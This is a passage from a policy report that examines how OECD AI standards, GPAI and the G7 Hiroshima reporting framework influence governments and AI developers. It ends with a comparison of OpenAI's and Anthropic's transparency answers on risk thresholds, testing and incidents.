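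In January 2026 the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a policy research institute, published a study of the merged GPAI and what Korea could gain from it, which takes a more critical view of how members use the partnership. According to ZDNet Korea's (2026) summary of the study, leading countries use the partnership to get help with designing and carrying out policy, take part in joint research projects and hear from experts outside government. They also use international comparisons and peer pressure to spread policies. The OECD's peer reviews work in much the same way.

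The study also examined the limits of Korea's own participation. Kim Byung-woo, a researcher at the institute, said Korea had concentrated on publicising its policies. He wanted it to propose subjects, join projects and use GPAI's discussions in designing policy at home. Kim was concerned with Korea's international influence, so the study does not evaluate GPAI as a whole. But Korea was a founding member and was about to take the chair. If even such a committed government used GPAI mainly to present its existing policies, the partnership probably has little effect on policy in less active countries.

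## How OECD standards on AI take effect

GPAI's reports and meetings may change few national policies, but the OECD also writes standards, and some of their wording has ended up in law. The most important standard is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings, starting in September 2018. Ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019, about eight months after the first meeting, which is quick for an agreement among dozens of governments.

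### What adherence commits a country to

Like other OECD Recommendations, the Recommendation on AI has no legal force. It calls on adherents, and on the companies and people who build or run AI systems, to promote its principles and carry them out. It contains no sanctions, no complaints procedure and no deadline for countries to change their laws.

By December 2023, the OECD Recommendation on AI had 46 adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD now requires any country that wants to join GPAI to adhere to it.

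The OECD follows up mainly by asking governments what they have done, a method it described in its first full report on how adherents were carrying out the Recommendation (OECD, 2024). Twice a year, it surveys officials in 70 jurisdictions about their AI policies and adds their answers to a public database, which held 1,020 initiatives by January 2024. For the report, the OECD also sent adherents a questionnaire about their difficulties and their views on advanced AI. Only 17 respondents answered the question about the main opportunities and only seven answered the one about the main risks, yet the report presents the answers on risk as the views of "most Adherents".

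Governments therefore report on themselves to a committee of their own officials. In 2024 the OECD was also preparing reviews of AI policy in Germany and Egypt, but the Recommendation does not oblige adherents to undergo such reviews.

The next full report is due by May 2029, five years after the last revision, and later reports are due at least every ten years. The committee can report sooner, as it did with interim reports in 2021 and 2023, but if it keeps to the minimum, the report after 2029 might not appear until 2039.

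### The principles and the 2024 revision

The Recommendation has five principles for everyone involved with AI:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

In five further recommendations, the OECD advises governments to invest in research, develop the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their regulation, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. The OECD calls all ten the AI Principles.

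Ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024, partly in response to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). They added passages on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. They also changed the parts on safety and accountability, which matter most for frontier AI.

Under the safety principle, an AI system should work properly and pose no "unreasonable" risk to safety or security, whether in normal use, foreseeable misuse or adverse conditions. According to a clause added in 2024, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour". The OECD's 2024 report links the proposal for this clause to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a central topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

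This passage probably comes closest to addressing the worst fears about frontier AI, but it does not say who must provide the mechanism. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, while a company that has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cannot recall the copies other people run. Both companies could plausibly claim to have done what was "appropriate".

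Under the accountability principle, developers and users of AI should keep track of data, processes and decisions so that they can analyse a system's outputs and answer inquiries. They should also manage risks throughout the system's life. In 2019, these two duties were part of the safety principle. A later revision moved them to accountability because they apply to every principle, and added cooperation with suppliers, users and others.

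A frontier developer that took these passages seriously would test a model before release, monitor it afterwards and make sure it could shut the model down. But the Recommendation does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for or what level of risk should stop a release, and it does not recommend an independent check. The same duties apply to a frontier model and to a program that sorts job applications, though how they apply depends on context and on the "state of the art". An advantage of that phrase is that expectations can rise as safety methods improve, without another round of negotiation.

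Some adherents expressed similar doubts in the 2024 report. They suggested assessing whether the principles suit frontier models, and one wanted further standards and more work on how effective the principles are against frontier risks.

### How the OECD's definition reached EU law

The OECD's definition of an "AI system" is the best example of OECD wording becoming law. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. By 2023 this definition fitted chatbots badly, because their main output is text and they acquire some of their objectives in training, without a programmer specifying them. The OECD published a revised definition with an explanation of each change.

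| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | Systems can learn objectives that nobody programmed |
| Process | not described | the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input matters, and can come from people or machines |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" | Generative AI clearly counts |
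| Surroundings | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Variation between systems | autonomy | autonomy and "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use |

Officials approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November. They acted before the five-year report, due the following spring, partly because the OECD wanted its definition to match the rules that the European Union and Japan were preparing. The OECD said this alignment would reinforce its "foundational position" in AI governance. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD made the change expecting the EU to use the new definition.

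The EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats most of the OECD's definition of an AI system, including the passage on inferring outputs from inputs. It also keeps a phrase from the OECD's 2019 version, "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had just dropped that phrase because it worried readers might think it described one system whose autonomy changed over time. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, followed the OECD's wording even more closely in its 2024 convention on AI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology used the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in its risk management framework.

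European lawmakers had several reasons to use the OECD's definition of AI. Most of their governments had helped write it, since 22 of the EU's 27 members belong to the OECD, and the EU itself takes part in the organisation's work. The definition names no programming techniques, whereas the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act relied on a list of them that lawmakers would have had to keep updating. A shared definition also helps companies that sell in several markets, because they can often use the same test to decide whether a product counts as AI. The EU also influenced the OECD's text, since the 2021 draft listed "content" among the outputs of AI before the OECD definition did.

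The most important reason is probably that a definition imposes no duties. Governments that disagree about how strictly to regulate AI can still agree on what it is. This makes the case a weaker precedent for frontier AI, where the hard questions are about duties. The AI Act's special rules for the most capable models also rest on a category that the OECD definition does not supply, general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk".

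### Guidance for companies and ministries

Adherents told the OECD in 2024 that their main difficulty was turning broad principles into practical measures. The OECD has since produced more detailed guidance for companies and a tool for governments. It has also tried to give policymakers a clearer picture of what AI can do.

The OECD (2026) approved its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI in January, and released it in February at the India AI Impact Summit. It is for companies that invest in, develop or use AI, and it applies the OECD's existing Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to them. Following it is voluntary. A company selling an AI agent that writes software, for example, would take six steps:

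1. Build responsible conduct into its policies and management systems.
2. Look for harm that the agent causes or could cause, such as helping someone break into a computer network.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm, perhaps by limiting what the agent can access.
4. Track whether these measures work.
5. Communicate what it has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help others to provide one, where appropriate.

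Each step in the guidance begins with a guide to matching provisions in other risk frameworks, so a company that already follows one of them can see what is left to do. According to the OECD's summary, the other frameworks are weaker on consulting affected people and on remedy. The OECD also planned an online tool for comparing national frameworks with the guidance. The tool was due in mid-2026, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

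AusNCP is Australia's National Contact Point, one of the offices that governments set up under the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. These offices hear complaints about companies and can offer mediation, but they cannot impose fines. They give people outside a company a way to challenge its conduct, which the Recommendation on AI does not provide. The guidance may therefore have somewhat more practical force than its voluntary status suggests.

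OECD Watch, a civil society network, campaigned for two years for a strong text. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it says the final version is useful but is disappointed that it fails to identify many of the risks to people and the environment. For a frontier developer, the bigger problem may be that the guidance's six steps set no limit on how much risk a company may accept.

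The AI Policy Toolkit is for government officials and the development agencies that support them. The OECD presented it to a wider audience at a side event of its ministerial meeting in June 2026. Officials answer questions on up to six subjects:

- governance and institutions
- research and investment
- energy, connectivity and computing
- data
- adoption of AI
- skills and education

For each policy, respondents choose "No/Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes/Implemented". Completing one subject takes about 15 to 30 minutes, according to the OECD's FAQ page, *AI Policy Toolkit*.

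The toolkit then lists gaps and uses AI to find examples from other countries. OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* gives the example of a digital ministry in an emerging economy that is updating its AI strategy. The ministry finds that it has a strategy and a national AI body but no formal oversight mechanism or AI training for public servants. The toolkit shows it how governments in the same region have handled both gaps and, where possible, whom to contact. The examples come from more than 2,000 initiatives in over 80 jurisdictions. Governments submit these themselves, and the OECD does not check whether the policies worked.

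Participants in the design workshops and interviews did not want a test of compliance. The toolkit therefore gives no scores or rankings, and the answers stay private unless the officials share them. This should encourage honest answers, but it prevents other governments from using the toolkit to pressure a country that has done little. In the 2024 report, some adherents had instead asked for a way to monitor and report on progress. The OECD released the toolkit without formally testing the whole system, and planned to do so in the second half of 2026.

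None of the six subjects is frontier safety. A ministry will find plenty of material for a national AI strategy, but will probably need to look elsewhere when deciding how to test a new frontier model.

The AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, relate more closely to frontier AI. They are meant to give policymakers a plain-language comparison of AI with human abilities. Six of the nine scales cover thinking and communication, including language, creativity and the ability to judge one's own reasoning. The other three cover vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

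Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 is performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that experts place AI at the highest level where it performs reliably. They use formal tests where they exist and their own judgement elsewhere, as in much of creativity and social interaction.

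So far the indicators have been most useful for studying jobs. The OECD (2026) compared them with the abilities that different occupations require. It found that current AI came closest to meeting the demands of routine information processing and administrative work, and was furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve contextual judgement, understanding people and taking responsibility.

The OECD also suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which would let governments check companies' claims for themselves. But the experts settled the ratings in November 2024, so they describe models that are now almost two years old. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledged the need for an update and promised one for early 2026. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta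 version in 2026 and listed updating them as a priority.

Also, none of the nine scales directly measures the danger that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and more frequent updates would not change that. A model does not have to match human creativity or robotic skill to provide such help.

### Do the standards change conduct?

There is fairly good evidence that the OECD's AI principles, as well as its definition, have influenced governments. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national AI strategies draw on the principles. The 2024 report also finds the principles reflected in the approaches of Israel and the United Kingdom. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 adherents had one by January 2024.

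It is much harder to say how many of these policies would have existed without the Recommendation, because interest in AI grew everywhere during those years. The report's examples of transparency measures include a French law from 2016, three years before the Recommendation. The law may be consistent with the principles, but they cannot have caused it. The OECD repeatedly finds "progress by Adherents" from examples like this, which show that countries have relevant policies but are much weaker evidence of why they adopted them.

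Comparing adherents with other countries does not settle the matter either. Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of the database's 1,020 initiatives. If all the adherents and the EU were among the 70 jurisdictions, they reported about 18 initiatives each, compared with seven for the rest. But OECD members are mostly rich and used to answering OECD surveys, so they would probably have reported more even if they had not adhered.

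The evidence that the Recommendation has influenced frontier developers is weaker still. The report's examples under the safety principle include impact assessments for government systems in Canada and self-driving car laws in six countries, but none deals with testing or shutting down a frontier model. Better evidence would be a developer that delayed a release, or built a new way to shut down a model, because of the Recommendation. A company that already had such safeguards in 2024 could satisfy the new override clause without changing anything.

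The OECD regularly surveys governments about their policies, so its survey would miss most effects on companies even if there were any. The OECD (2026) has since published an index to track progress in implementing the Recommendation, but the index measures results such as AI investment and research output, according to the toolkit's question page. A country could do well on both while its developers took serious risks.

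Another, more basic objection is that the principles are so broad that governments with opposed policies can all claim to comply. The OECD counts both the EU's binding AI Act and the United Kingdom's much looser, non-statutory approach as signs of its influence. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, including China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation, which includes respect for democratic values. If almost any policy is compatible with a standard, knowing that a government adheres to it does little to help predict what that government will do.

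The OECD argues that common terms let countries work together even when their approaches differ. This is convincing for the definition of an AI system. Regulators in Brussels and Tokyo can disagree about what a company must do and still mean roughly the same thing by "AI", which makes their rules easier to compare and later reconcile.

The argument is weaker for the principles themselves. Two regulators could accept every word of the safety principle and still disagree about releasing the same model, because it sets no threshold for "unreasonable" risk. They would need shared definitions of dangerous abilities, adequate tests and the point at which a developer should stop to make their decisions compatible. The history of the "AI system" definition suggests that the OECD could negotiate some of these, especially if a large jurisdiction needed them for its own law.

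## How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, organisations that develop or use advanced AI describe how they manage its risks, and the OECD publishes the answers under the organisations' names. The framework reaches companies more directly than OECD standards on AI, which mostly reach them through governments.

### How the G7 gave the OECD the task

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October its leaders issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers. They also told ministers to complete a broader policy framework by the end of the year, in cooperation with GPAI and the OECD (G7, 2023).

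The Code was voluntary, so the G7 needed a way to find out whether developers were following it. Ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 called for tools to monitor how organisations applied it. The G7's working group on digital policy then asked the OECD to develop them, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The request covered only organisations that chose to apply the Code, so the OECD had no mandate to examine developers that did not.

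Some of the companies that later filled in the questionnaire helped to shape it. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the members of a task force that advised on the framework, along with public research bodies such as France's national metrology laboratory. The companies' involvement probably made the questions easier to answer and companies more willing to take part. It also gave them a chance to argue against questions they did not want.

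GPAI has little formal say over the framework. The published rules give its Plenary no vote on the questions or on any organisation's report, though the Plenary could presumably press for more or less effort on the framework through GPAI's programme of work. Ministers in the GPAI Council named improvements to the framework as a priority in February 2026, three months before the OECD released a new version. But G7 ministers had already asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the published reports easier to understand, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the civil society AI policy group CAIDP. The revision therefore probably owed more to the G7 than to GPAI.

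Keeping the Plenary out has an advantage. A GPAI report needs the consent of 47 members, while a company's report needs only the company's.

### The Code's 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. In compact form, it asks them to:

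1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about risks and incidents with others;
5. adopt policies for governing AI and managing its risks;
6. invest in security controls;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
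8. do research on safety;
9. apply AI to global challenges;
10. support technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they use.

Organisations should follow these actions "in line with a risk-based approach", which leaves each developer to decide how much testing or security its systems need. The ninth action has little to do with preventing harm, so an organisation can report at length on that part of the Code without describing any safeguards.

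### Version 1 and its open questions

The OECD tested a draft of the framework between July and September 2024 with 20 organisations in ten countries. They included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, universities and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing. None came from France, or from Italy, which held the G7 presidency that year.

The first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 39 questions in seven sections. Most called for essay answers, such as "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" That question still appears in a test report filled with placeholder Latin under the name ExampleCompany (2025).

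The framework set no page limit, and an organisation could report on its practices as a whole, on a particular model or on both. Some questions combined several subjects. One in the first section covered risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for disclosing vulnerabilities, so an organisation could answer one part at length and say little about the others. The format suited both start-ups and cloud computing companies, but it made their reports hard to compare.

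### What the OECD checks before publishing

Under the rules for version 1, the OECD secretariat checks whether the organisation is in an eligible country, whether it has answered every question and whether its links work. It does not assess whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* kept the same three checks. The current website adds a blunter disclaimer that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. So a developer could pass the checks by claiming to have tested a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities and providing a working link.

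Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear with their logos on a list called the HAIP Brand. The OECD warns that listing an organisation does not mean endorsing its practices or systems, or certifying that it complies with the Code. But a customer could easily take a logo on an OECD website as a sign of approval.

The OECD's main sanction is to remove an organisation from the list. It can do this if the organisation has not reported for more than a year, ignores a request for a further submission, knowingly gave inaccurate answers, or acted out of line with what it reported. The last ground could give the reports some force, because researchers, journalists or employees could compare a company's answers with its behaviour. However, the rules include no complaints procedure, and the secretariat does not check the answers itself.

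The yearly deadline has not been strict in practice. OpenAI's first report dates from April 2025 and its second covers the third quarter of 2026, at least 14 months later. The OECD was partly responsible for the gap, because it was preparing a new questionnaire and had little reason to insist on another round of the old one. For version 2.0, the OECD "invites" organisations to update their reports annually.

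### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more reports from smaller firms and from firms that use AI without building models (OECD, 2026). According to the pilot's instructions, completing a report takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can gather the information.

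The new version distinguishes three roles. A model developer builds and trains models, an application developer turns them into products, and a deployer puts those products to use. The three groups no longer answer exactly the same questions, as Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French press report on the launch, pointed out. The differences are small, though. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is a single form that marks which roles each question suits, and at least 20 of the 31 questions suit all three. Only the question about the sources of training data is meant for model developers alone.

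The seven sections stayed the same. Version 2.0 links each of them to actions in the Code:

| Section | Actions in the Code | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Managing risks and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
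| Identifying AI-generated content | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 39 | 31 |

The totals exaggerate how much shorter the form has become, because the 31 questions come with more than 40 lettered follow-ups. The type of answer has changed more than the length. Version 1 had an open question that began, "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all". The new form has the question "What security measures are used in testing AI systems?" and lists 15 measures to tick, such as cutting test systems off from outside networks or limiting which websites they can reach. Anyone can now count how many organisations say they restrict internet access during tests. A tick doesn't show how well a restriction works, so several questions combine boxes with written descriptions, as the OECD's *Inside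 AI risk management* points out.

The questions about AI agents are new. The form asks whether an organisation develops or deploys agentic AI systems, and those that do must indicate how they control them. The choices include limits on an agent's tools, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. An organisation can also tick "Not currently implemented", though few companies would probably want to publish that. Other questions cover risks from several agents interacting and the ability to interrupt an agent or withdraw its authority. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0 build or deploy agents, so these questions apply to most participants.

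Version 1 included a question about how organisations work with others to reduce systemic risks. In version 2.0, the question instead covers risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts". Version 2.0 keeps the phrase "systemic risks" for a tick box about public documentation.

A new question in version 2.0 may matter more for frontier AI. It asks organisations how they define the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" unless adequately mitigated, a point that the OECD Recommendation on AI leaves open. The form mentions dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If enough developers give precise answers, the OECD could compare them and perhaps work towards a common threshold. But organisations without formal thresholds may describe how they make decisions instead, so many answers could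 be vague.

Some of the tick boxes read more like legal arguments than safeguards. Among the copyright options, an organisation can tick a box stating that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of data. This resembles the argument developers make for training on other people's work without permission, and an organisation can tick the box without disclosing what data it used.

The OECD can change the form much faster than it can change its formal standards. The new version includes a question about publishing statistics on AI use and a box for testing in under-represented languages. Both come from commitments that developers made in connection with the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, about three months before the launch.

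Companies that operate in the EU can reuse some of the evidence they prepare under the AI Act in their Hiroshima answers, which should save them some work. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. It found that 80% of the new questions refer to requirements covered by the Act or its code of practice for general-purpose models, and that 58% of these have strong or partial alignment. This means that slightly less than half of all the new questions are at least partly aligned. The Hiroshima answers also have the advantage of being public.

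### Which organisations may report

To take part in the framework, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. Romanian organisations, for example, qualify because their country is an adherent, while the Indian technology company Infosys probably qualified through India's membership of GPAI. A country's membership of the Hiroshima Friends Group, a wider circle of governments that support the Hiroshima process, does not make its organisations eligible.

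China meets none of the conditions, and its support for the G20's AI principles in 2019 did not make it an adherent. A developer based in China, such as DeepSeek, therefore cannot submit a report, and the OECD's list of published reports includes none from Chinese organisations.

The published rules do not define "based", so a Chinese company could conceivably try to get around this by reporting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A French company that uses a Chinese model can also report as a deployer and describe its own precautions. But it will usually know little about how the developer trained the model, secured it or tested it for dangerous abilities, which is the information that would be most useful for a frontier developer to disclose.

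The rule is understandable for a G7 project that builds on OECD principles, and it keeps the OECD from associating its name with companies whose governments have not accepted those principles. But the OECD doesn't verify or endorse the reports, so it would risk fairly little by accepting Chinese ones. Excluding them means that even if every eligible company took part, the framework would leave out developers in one of the main countries building frontier AI.

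### Who has reported so far

Publications give the number of first-round reports as 19, 20, 24 or 25. All four figures are correct for different dates, as the publication dates on the OECD's list show:

| Date | Reports published | What had been added |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | The initial group |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA |
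| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |
| 2 October 2026 | 56 | 31 reports under version 2.0 |
| 19 November 2026 | 60 | Four more under version 2.0 |

Sources give different figures for the first round of reports. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives 19, while the OECD's first analysis covered 20 and Bogen and colleagues studied 24. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it gave the first-round total as 25. CAIDP also mentions a first wave of 17, but its list leaves out two small organisations, MGOIT and West Lake.

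The 60 reports come from 44 organisations, because 16 of the original 25 have reported again. Japan and the United States supplied 16 of the first 24. France had no reports in 2025 but accounted for nine of the 31 published on 2 October 2026, more than any other country. It held the G7 presidency that year and hosted the launch of version 2.0, which probably encouraged French organisations to report. Participants range from OpenAI to RATP, the Paris transport operator, and a Korean preparatory school.

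At the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list. The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis.

Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had a report online by the end of November, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Amazon or Mistral AI. Anthropic reported even though it was not on the list of pledges. Some of the missing organisations may still report in time, since the OECD now says its analysis will cover submissions up to 15 January 2027.

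Coverage of the frontier developers is good but incomplete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google have reported under both versions, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them in 2026. Amazon's only report is from October 2025. Mistral AI, Meta and xAI have never published one, although Mistral AI and Meta sat on the task force that advised on the questions. All three are in eligible countries and could report at any time, but the OECD has no power to make them.

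## What the Hiroshima reports have shown

Three groups of researchers have studied the first round of Hiroshima reports. The OECD analysed 20 of them in September 2025. Academics at three Japanese universities interviewed staff at 11 of the organisations that had reported. Bogen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Brookings Institution or the Center for Democracy & Technology, read 24 reports and surveyed people who might use them. All three groups found that companies had benefited from writing the reports but that the results were hard to compare, and none tested whether the answers were true.

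### What the companies wrote

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers the organisations' answers by subject, and its shorter article, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings. The most useful finding for frontier AI is that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar ways to mark AI-generated content.

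The OECD also reported that research and investment in AI safety were growing. A single round of reports is poor evidence of growth, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. The 20 organisations also chose to take part, and an organisation with weak safeguards could have stayed away.

Bogen and colleagues looked more closely at the form of the answers and found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also covered particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Eight wrote mostly as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten mixed these perspectives or took another approach. A customer comparing two suppliers could therefore find that one describes how it tests a model and the other describes its committees.

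The reports also differed by type of company. Smaller developers often wrote in detail about testing but said little about governance. Telecoms operators and IT services firms described their ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews, but paid limited attention to the risks of frontier models. Foundation model developers had the most to report, but some gave fairly vague answers or referred readers to documents on their own websites. Bogen and colleagues suspect that intense public scrutiny makes these companies more careful about what they write.

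The reports are particularly hard to use as evidence because most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or trying out, and because they gave few numbers. Many described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but they rarely gave error rates or other results showing how well the system withstood the tests.

Some answers lacked detail partly because many questions in version 1 of the questionnaire asked whether an organisation did something, without asking how. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data.

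The survey by Bogen and colleagues drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the figure cannot be generalized to a wider population. But people in those networks probably follow AI policy more closely than most, which suggests that few customers or investors know the reports exist.

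Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Brookings says the donations did not influence the findings. The study is fairly critical of how large developers answered, so there is no obvious sign of such influence.

### Why companies reported, and the argument over ranking

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, tried to find out why companies had taken part. They approached all 19 organisations that had reported by the end of April 2025 and interviewed eleven: seven Japanese companies, Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. The interviews took about 30 to 45 minutes per company and were mostly with the people who had written the answers. The researchers promised anonymity. They could not arrange interviews with the other eight organisations,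 which included Anthropic and several very small ones, so the findings mostly reflect large companies, especially Japanese ones.

The companies wrote for different readers. Some wanted to show the G7 and the OECD that they supported international norms, while others hoped to influence regulators at home. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for customers choosing a supplier, and some reports were for the general public. The reports vary in length and detail partly because an engineer at a client firm and a shareholder want to know different things.

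Many interviewees also said that writing the report had helped them internally, because answering the questions required them to bring together departments that did not normally discuss AI risk. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists these benefits among the framework's advantages. The claim is plausible, but the evidence comes from people describing the value of their own work, and the Japanese study gives no example of a company that changed a safeguard as a result. Some companies had mainly reorganised information that was already public, so they may have learned less.

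In June 2025, the researchers met at the University of Tokyo with Japanese officials, other academics and most of the interviewees. They showed the group criteria for judging the reports, along with a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. The OECD article goes further and claims "broad agreement" that reporting should not become a competition. It argues that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

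This argument has some merit, because a company that admits a gap in its testing could score worse than one that leaves the gap out. Ema and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the idea that once a measure matters, people aim for it and it becomes less reliable. For example, companies would write longer reports if length earned points.

But a company with weak safeguards has as much reason to oppose a ranking as an honest one. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist anything that makes reports easier to compare if it would expose how far behind they are. They add that companies with better practices gain little reputation from reporting if nobody can tell their practices from anyone else's. Comparing answers to one question at a time avoids some of the problems of an overall score but has its own difficulties.

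### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same questions

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on the OECD's website nine minutes apart on 15 April 2025. Both companies build frontier models and answered version 1 of the questionnaire, so their reports should be among the easiest to compare.

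| Question, in short | OpenAI's answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do you define and classify risks, such as unreasonable ones? | Names two levels, "High" and "Critical", and what each requires | Refers to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its own website |
| Do you use incident reports, including other organisations', to identify risks? | "yes" | "yes" |
| When do you test in secure environments, and how? | Lists three situations and controls such as restricted access and audit logs | Refers to its Transparency Hub |
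| Do you use independent experts to assess risks? | Names the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR and Apollo | Refers to its Transparency Hub |

The answers on thresholds differ most. OpenAI says it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it can deploy a model that scores "High" or further develop one that scores "Critical". At least on paper, this policy could stop a model's development as well as its release. The answer is specific enough for someone to ask later whether OpenAI kept to it.

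However, the answer leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the policy, including how much help with a cyberattack would make a model "High", who decides, and what would count as sufficient. It also describes a separate company-wide scheme that sorts risks into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable, but not how that scheme relates to the two levels.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares developers' thresholds using their safety frameworks instead of their Hiroshima reports. It also found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, so a longer answer copied from OpenAI's framework might not have closed the gap.

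Anthropic's answer gives no information about thresholds except where to find it. More than 30 of the company's 39 answers do little more than refer to other pages. Those pages may contain more detail than OpenAI's answers, so the short answers are not evidence that Anthropic has weaker safeguards. But Anthropic can change the pages at any time, and the report would then no longer show what the company said in April 2025. This makes it hard to tell from the reports whether Anthropic has raised or lowered its standards over time.

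The two one-word answers about incidents are easy to compare, but they don't show how many incident reports either company used, where the reports came from or what the company changed in response. In a later answer, Anthropic adds that it has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capabilities. Anthropic doesn't say there whether it has ever reported an incident under this agreement.

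Some of these claims would be easier to check than others. METR or the UK institute could say so if OpenAI had invented its work with them. Outsiders have no similar way to check OpenAI's statement that its test environments "meet high security standards". The company also reports that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before launch. This is a useful measure of effort, but the results are in a separate document.

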